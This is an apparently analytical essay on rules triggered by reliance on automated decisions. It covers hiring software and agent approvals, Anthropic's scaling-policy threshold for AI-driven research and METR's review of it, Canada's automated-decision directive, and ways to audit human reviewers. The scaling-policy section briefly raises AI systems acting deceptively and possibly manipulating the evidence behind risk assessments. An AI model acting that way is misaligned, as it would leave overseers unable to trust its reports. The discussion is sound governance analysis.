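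Other explanations are possible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code's default settings required approval for every action at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. The Decoder mentions that experienced users set more ambitious tasks, which may need more interruptions. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

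Still, there is a good argument for reviewing some actions more closely than others. Suppose 8 of the day's 400 actions would do serious damage, such as deleting customer records. The user has 15 seconds for each action if she divides her 100 minutes evenly, but 12.5 minutes for each of the 8 if she reviews only those. If she catches a quarter of harmful actions in 15 seconds and three quarters in 12.5 minutes, she would catch six of the 8 instead of two.

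But someone or something has to find those 8 actions first. If software flags 6 of them, she catches 4.5 on average, which is still better than approving everything. If it flags only 2, she catches 1.5 and would have done better to check all 400 quickly. The quality of this upstream filtering therefore matters at least as much as the reviewer's care.

A law that counted approvals would push companies towards the 400 quick clicks. A law requiring meaningful review of every decision could also suit agents poorly, because most of an agent's actions, such as opening a file, aren't decisions about anyone. But the actions riskiest for a company aren't always the ones that matter to other people. An agent that screens job applications might send 300 rejections a day, each easy to reverse and harmless to the employer's computers. A filter built to protect those computers would let them all through,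 and the ICO would regard each rejection as a solely automated decision.

### When a laboratory relies on its own models

AI companies also use their own agents heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can test them, while researchers understand less and less of how their company builds them.

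One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, is close to a reliance trigger. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have some capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. Anthropic plans to respond by describing the systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its public risk reports.

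A separate threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met in either of these situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

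Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, risk reports with outside review and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

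The planned logging would leave a much better record than most employers keep. But people would mostly see what the AI picked out of the logs, so this too depends on a good filter. The policy recognises the related danger that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind the risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

#### Twice the progress takes much more than twice the work

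The policy gives an example of the rate of progress doubling. In an ordinary year, computing power might triple and algorithms might become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means making two ordinary years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

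Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input. If the two inputs matter about equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need a speed-up of about 10 times today, though she calls this very uncertain. Staff there informally report about 12 times.

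The choice of measure matters because a threshold of doubled productivity would have come much earlier than one of doubled progress. Anthropic clarified which it meant in April 2026, because its earlier wording could have meant either.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

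METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. This could still meet the threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

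The benchmark data are only the public part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

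Even so, METR saw far more than New York's inspectors or the drivers suing Uber did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling its access to internal data "unprecedented". He credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress ask to see the full report.

#### An estimate of 1.97

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty. It put the central estimate just below two and described that figure as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would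 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

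An estimate just under a limit resembles the case of the French firms with 49 employees, but one estimate is much weaker evidence of avoidance than thousands of tax returns. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The estimate is better evidence that a sharp limit encourages readers, and perhaps companies, to care too much about which side of it an uncertain number falls on.

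In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised the earlier February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

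Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors, which it had to file because it planned to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions:

| Date in 2026 | What the filing said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past |
| 10 November | Anthropic had met the threshold |

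According to the last version, Anthropic based this decision on its forecasts for future models and the general pace of its research, not on results from the models it already had. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

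Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had gone further a few days earlier. She interpreted METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Allowing for expectations lets a company act on a forecast instead of waiting to confirm a trend. A company that needs results from three new models to confirm a trend, and finishes one every two months, acts six months late. At twice the normal pace, those six months contain a year's worth of ordinary progress.

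The drawback is that forecasts are even harder to check than results. Anthropic's redactions included its forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify the models it refers to or specify the expected acceleration.

### What a threshold on observed reliance would reward

No published rule makes a laboratory's duties depend simply on how much of its research AI does without people. Such a rule is a natural idea, but the hiring cases suggest how it would go wrong.

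Suppose a rule applied once AI made half of a laboratory's research decisions. A laboratory near the limit could stay under it by having researchers confirm the AI's choice of experiments, and it would have little reason to record whether they ever chose differently. Humans would appear to make more of the decisions, but the research would be no slower or safer.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Because people were still involved in that work, a "solely automated" test probably wouldn't have triggered any regulation while progress roughly doubled. A threshold based on the pace of progress doesn't depend on who signs off on experiments.

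The other obvious measures have weaknesses too:

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
| Staff's estimate of their speed-up | About 12 times | People are poor judges of how much AI helps them |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Doesn't show by itself how much AI contributed |

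If the rule counted only what the company had observed, the company would also have a reason to observe less. If it never surveyed its staff or tracked its own speed, it could honestly report that it had seen no acceleration. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording makes that excuse harder to use, but the company still judges its own expectations.

November's announcement is some evidence, though not proof, that a company will do this honestly, since Anthropic said it had met its own threshold when its data would have allowed it to wait. But a company selling shares has a strong legal reason to disclose risks, and investors may like the news that its research is speeding up.

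The announcement also committed Anthropic to fairly little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, but under the policy those goals "are not hard commitments". In the cost model, an employer has little reason to avoid coverage when it is cheap. If meeting the threshold had required Anthropic to stop training new models, an estimate of 1.97 would have been worth billions of dollars more than one of 2.03, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was too wide to show which was right.

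## Rules that depend less on reliance

Legislators can avoid many problems of rules triggered by reliance by tying duties to something easier to observe, such as what a decision could do to a person. Canada's federal government has done this for its own departments since 2019 through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to systems that departments use to make decisions about people or related assessments.

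Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, such as one that summarises a client's file or picks job applicants for interview. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decision. The directive exempts software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying it takes no judgment.

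### Canada's four levels

Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, each department rates its own system by answering 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions cover precautions. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can deduct 15% from its risk score.

The table shows the main duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from seven months before the June 2025 revision.

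| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk points | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects of a decision | Minor, easily reversed | Moderate, probably reversible | Serious, hard to reverse | Very serious, irreversible |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
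| Who can make the final decision | The system | The system | Only a human | Only a human |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

*Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by the consultancy Button, describes the current approval rule as stricter, with deputy ministers approving systems at Level II and above.

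Under the draft, the individual reasons must include how officers used the system's output. An officer who admits relying on it heavily doesn't create extra duties for her department, so she has less reason to be vague.

However, the scoring creates new limits that departments have a reason to stay under. A system with 90 points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction for precautions lowers its score to 45%, which puts it at Level II, where it can decide without a human. Rewarding precautions seems reasonable, but the government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer, which gives a department near a limit a reason not to find out. One unknown answer worth four points could take a system from 88 points (52%) to 84 (just under 50%).

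### What departments did

In April 2024, the public register of these assessments had only 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The Treasury Board explained that many government uses of AI have no direct impact on people or businesses. That is plausible, but nobody could calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems the rule covered, as with New York's missing bias audits.

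A wider register, published in November 2025, makes an estimate more feasible. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its 409 systems from 42 institutions. About 21% used personal information, and the register entries for another 24% didn't specify the data used, so about 90 to 190 systems may use personal information. Researchers could check which of those make or support decisions and look for their assessments. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggested linking the two sets of records and noted that only some assessments were on the government's portal.

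Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explained how staff were trained or how they used their discretion. Readers of the register can learn that a tool exists, but usually not whether an officer questions its output.

Departments can still argue about what a tool contributes, as with the immigration department's Chinook tool. According to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), Chinook displays application data in a spreadsheet, and the department says that it neither makes nor recommends decisions. But the scope guide counts providing information to an officer as partial automation. The department agreed to do an assessment after a parliamentary committee recommended one. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) still gave autumn 2023 as the expected date. The Government of Canada's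 undated list, *Uses of technology across the department*, marks the assessment as "In progress" for a tool that matches Chinook's description.

The same list marks several tools for assigning applications to officers as "Not required", on the grounds that they don't make or recommend decisions. These tools follow rules that officers developed, and the scope guide says that systems using rules based on human experience and judgment can be covered. But the department may have been applying an older, narrower version of the directive.

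Reliance also matters again when an applicant goes to court. Karas and Asadi describe rulings in which applicants lost because they couldn't show how Chinook had affected their own cases. In another case, the judge set aside a refusal because its reasons were inadequate, and cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by such technology may not be best practice. Even if a department owes the same duties however much its officers rely on a tool, an applicant may need to prove that reliance with evidence the department has deleted.

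Button notes that no independent body enforces the directive and that the tax agency, a heavy user of automated decisions, is excluded. Canada has removed the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but a department can still save work by underrating its system, deciding that the tool doesn't assist judgment, or publishing its assessment late.

### Duties that rise gradually

A rule could depend on reliance without imposing its full cost at a single threshold. In the earlier cost model, an employer pays $60,000 a year as soon as the law applies. If the employer instead paid $600 for each percentage point of weight it gave the software, reducing the weight from 51% to 49% would save only $1,200, too little for most employers to reorganise their hiring.

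But an employer would save $36,000 by reducing the weight from 80% to 20%, whether it really made the change or only reported it on a form. Gradual duties remove most of the reward for a small adjustment, but not for greatly understating reliance. They also require the regulator to measure reliance across the whole scale, whereas with one threshold it only needs to know which side an employer is on.

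Test results would be a better basis for oversight rules than declared weights. For example, an employer might have to recheck five rejections a year for each percentage point of misleading scores that its managers follow in a test. At $7.50 per recheck, it would pay $375 for 50 rechecks if they follow 10% of the misleading scores, and $2,250 for 300 rechecks if they follow 60%. The employer could reduce this cost by helping its managers notice errors. It could also do so by telling them to ignore the software, so the test has to penalise rejecting good advice too.

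### Basic records for every use

Legislators could also require a short record whenever a tool's output about a person reaches someone deciding that person's case, and reserve audits and appeals for uses above a threshold. The record might contain the output, who saw it and when, and the decision. Most software could create this record automatically.

A duty to record reliance removes the incentive to leave it undocumented, because having no records is itself a violation. An employer that wants to avoid the heavier duties would have to falsify its records, which is riskier than keeping none.

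The record should also be specific enough to challenge. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, contrasts the vague reason "employment information" with the specific reason that an applicant had four recorded months of experience when twelve were required. An applicant who receives the specific reason can check whether the four months are correct. Thornhill also asks for records, made at the time, of what the human reviewer actually considered.

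A general duty to publish information is easier to satisfy badly. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, Region (2026) reported that many were hard to find and some contained little detail. Notices sent to individuals are more visible, but people may ignore them if they get one for every trivial use. It seems better to record every use but send people reasons only after an unfavourable decision. US lenders already send such reasons, whether or not software was involved.

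### Checking whether review is real

Any of these rules would work better if regulators could tell a careful reviewer from a nominal one. The evidence companies can use in Colorado mostly concerns whether a reviewer had the opportunity to decide independently. The checks below are meant to measure how reviewers use that opportunity.

#### Recording a judgment first

If reviewers record an answer before they see the software's output, an auditor can count how often they change it afterward. For example, if an employer does this for 500 applications, reviewers' first answers might differ from the software's in 100 of them, and reviewers might then switch to the software's answer in 60. The software would have changed 12% of all decisions, and reviewers would have switched in 60% of disagreements.

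Reviewing the 500 applications at 10 minutes each costs $3,750. A random sample is much cheaper than reviewing all 10,000 this way, but the software has to choose it, or managers will pick easy cases. Reviewers could also cheat by looking up the score elsewhere or recording "undecided" every time. And a person who has committed to an answer may become too reluctant to change it, so the check could alter how much she relies on the software.

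#### Logging time and reasons

Time logs cost almost nothing, but they only record how long a file was open, which is the most time a reviewer could have spent on the case. Written reasons cost the model employer $7,500 a year if each takes one minute, and a reviewer can still paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write a different one for each.

In a Canadian case that Karas and Asadi describe, an officer's notes on a study permit consisted largely of boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge said that boilerplate isn't automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. An auditor could test reasons more easily by removing the names from 20 files, shuffling the reasons and asking someone to match them to the files. If that person can't do much better than chance, the reasons probably contain little about the individual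 cases. Even accurate matching wouldn't prove that the reviewer wrote her reasons before seeing the score.

#### Planting known errors

An auditor can plant test cases like those in the proposed Colorado study, with wrong outputs attached, and count how many the reviewer accepts. This is the most direct measure of whether the reviewer catches the software's mistakes.

A small test gives a very uncertain estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. If a reviewer misses 30% of planted errors, she will miss an average of 6 in a test with 20, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2. She would miss exactly 6 only 19% of the time, and between 3 and 9 about 92% of the time. An employer that disciplined everyone who missed more than 6 would discipline her in 39% of tests, although her true miss rate is the same in all of them.

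The auditor has to estimate the true rate from the result. The table assumes each case takes an hour to prepare and 10 minutes to review, at $45 an hour.

| Planted errors | Misses | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% | $1,050 |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | $10,500 |
| 500 | 150 | 26% to 34% | $26,250 |

An employer who gave 20 cases to each of 10 reviewers would therefore learn a fair amount about the group but little about any one reviewer.

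A reviewer who rejects every output would catch every planted error, so the test also needs cases in which the software is right. An employer that writes its own test can make the errors obvious, and reviewers may warn each other about cases that look planted. An outside auditor could reduce both problems by using disguised real files. The auditor should also limit how many errors it plants, because reviewers may become more alert than usual if the test raises the software's error rate from, say, its normal 2% to 20%.

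#### Auditing the accuracy of overrides

In an audit of overrides, independent experts judge whether the reviewer was right to depart from the software. The draft of Canada's directive would require departments to document overrides and use them to find problems, which would give the experts cases to check.

The audit also has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and she corrects only the five most obvious, all her overrides are right but 95 errors remain. Having two experts each spend 10 minutes per case on 100 overrides and 100 agreements would cost $3,000. The experts' judgments would be less reliable for hiring than for, say, benefit eligibility, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The employer could also influence the result by choosing sympathetic experts or telling them what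 the reviewer decided.

### Evidence before a tool is used

Green would require evidence much earlier, before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirically that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification. Green calls this institutional oversight, because it makes the agency responsible for showing that the arrangement works instead of leaving a junior official to catch errors.

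Under this proposal, adding a nominal reviewer wouldn't help an agency unless it could show that the reviewer improved the decisions. Canada's assessment also happens before a system goes live, but its questions about precautions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and don't include a test of whether officers catch errors.

An agency could still run its trial with its best staff and plenty of time, then give ordinary staff 200 cases a day, so it would have to repeat the test after the tool was in use. The trial should also compare the reviewer using the software with the reviewer alone and the software alone. Otherwise, an agency might reject an imperfect tool and keep a worse manual process. Democratic approval makes sense for a welfare agency but not for a shop's hiring software, so a private employer would need approval from a regulator or an independent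 auditor instead.

### Who would bear the costs

Small organisations would find testing expensive. A planted-error test that costs $10,500 adds about $1 per application for an employer with 10,000 applicants and $52.50 for one with 200. Exempting small employers would create another threshold to stay below, like the French one at 50 employees. A vendor could instead run one test across many small customers, although the combined result might hide a few very careless customers.

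Reviewers also have reason to object. A company that logs every file they open can use the data to make reviewers work faster, as Cigna's monthly scorecards showed. Das and colleagues worry that automation may lead managers to evaluate public servants on their throughput instead of their judgment. Regulators could require results only for whole teams and bar employers from using them to set pay. This would lose little, because 20 planted cases are too few to judge one person fairly.

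Broad rules can also cover trivial tools. Canada excludes spam filters, checks for empty fields and chatbots that direct people to a website, but some tools, such as Chinook, are hard to classify. Misclassifying a tool matters less if the only consequence is an automatic log entry than if the organisation must commission an expert review.

Canada's directive requires a human decision at Levels III and IV even if the software is more accurate than the officer. This can make results worse, as it does when doctors overrule good advice. If tests consistently show that an officer's overrides do more harm than good, a department could improve accuracy by no longer having her routinely review the software's output and giving her more time for appeals. Legislators may still want a person to be accountable for every serious refusal, but they would then have to justify the extra errors.
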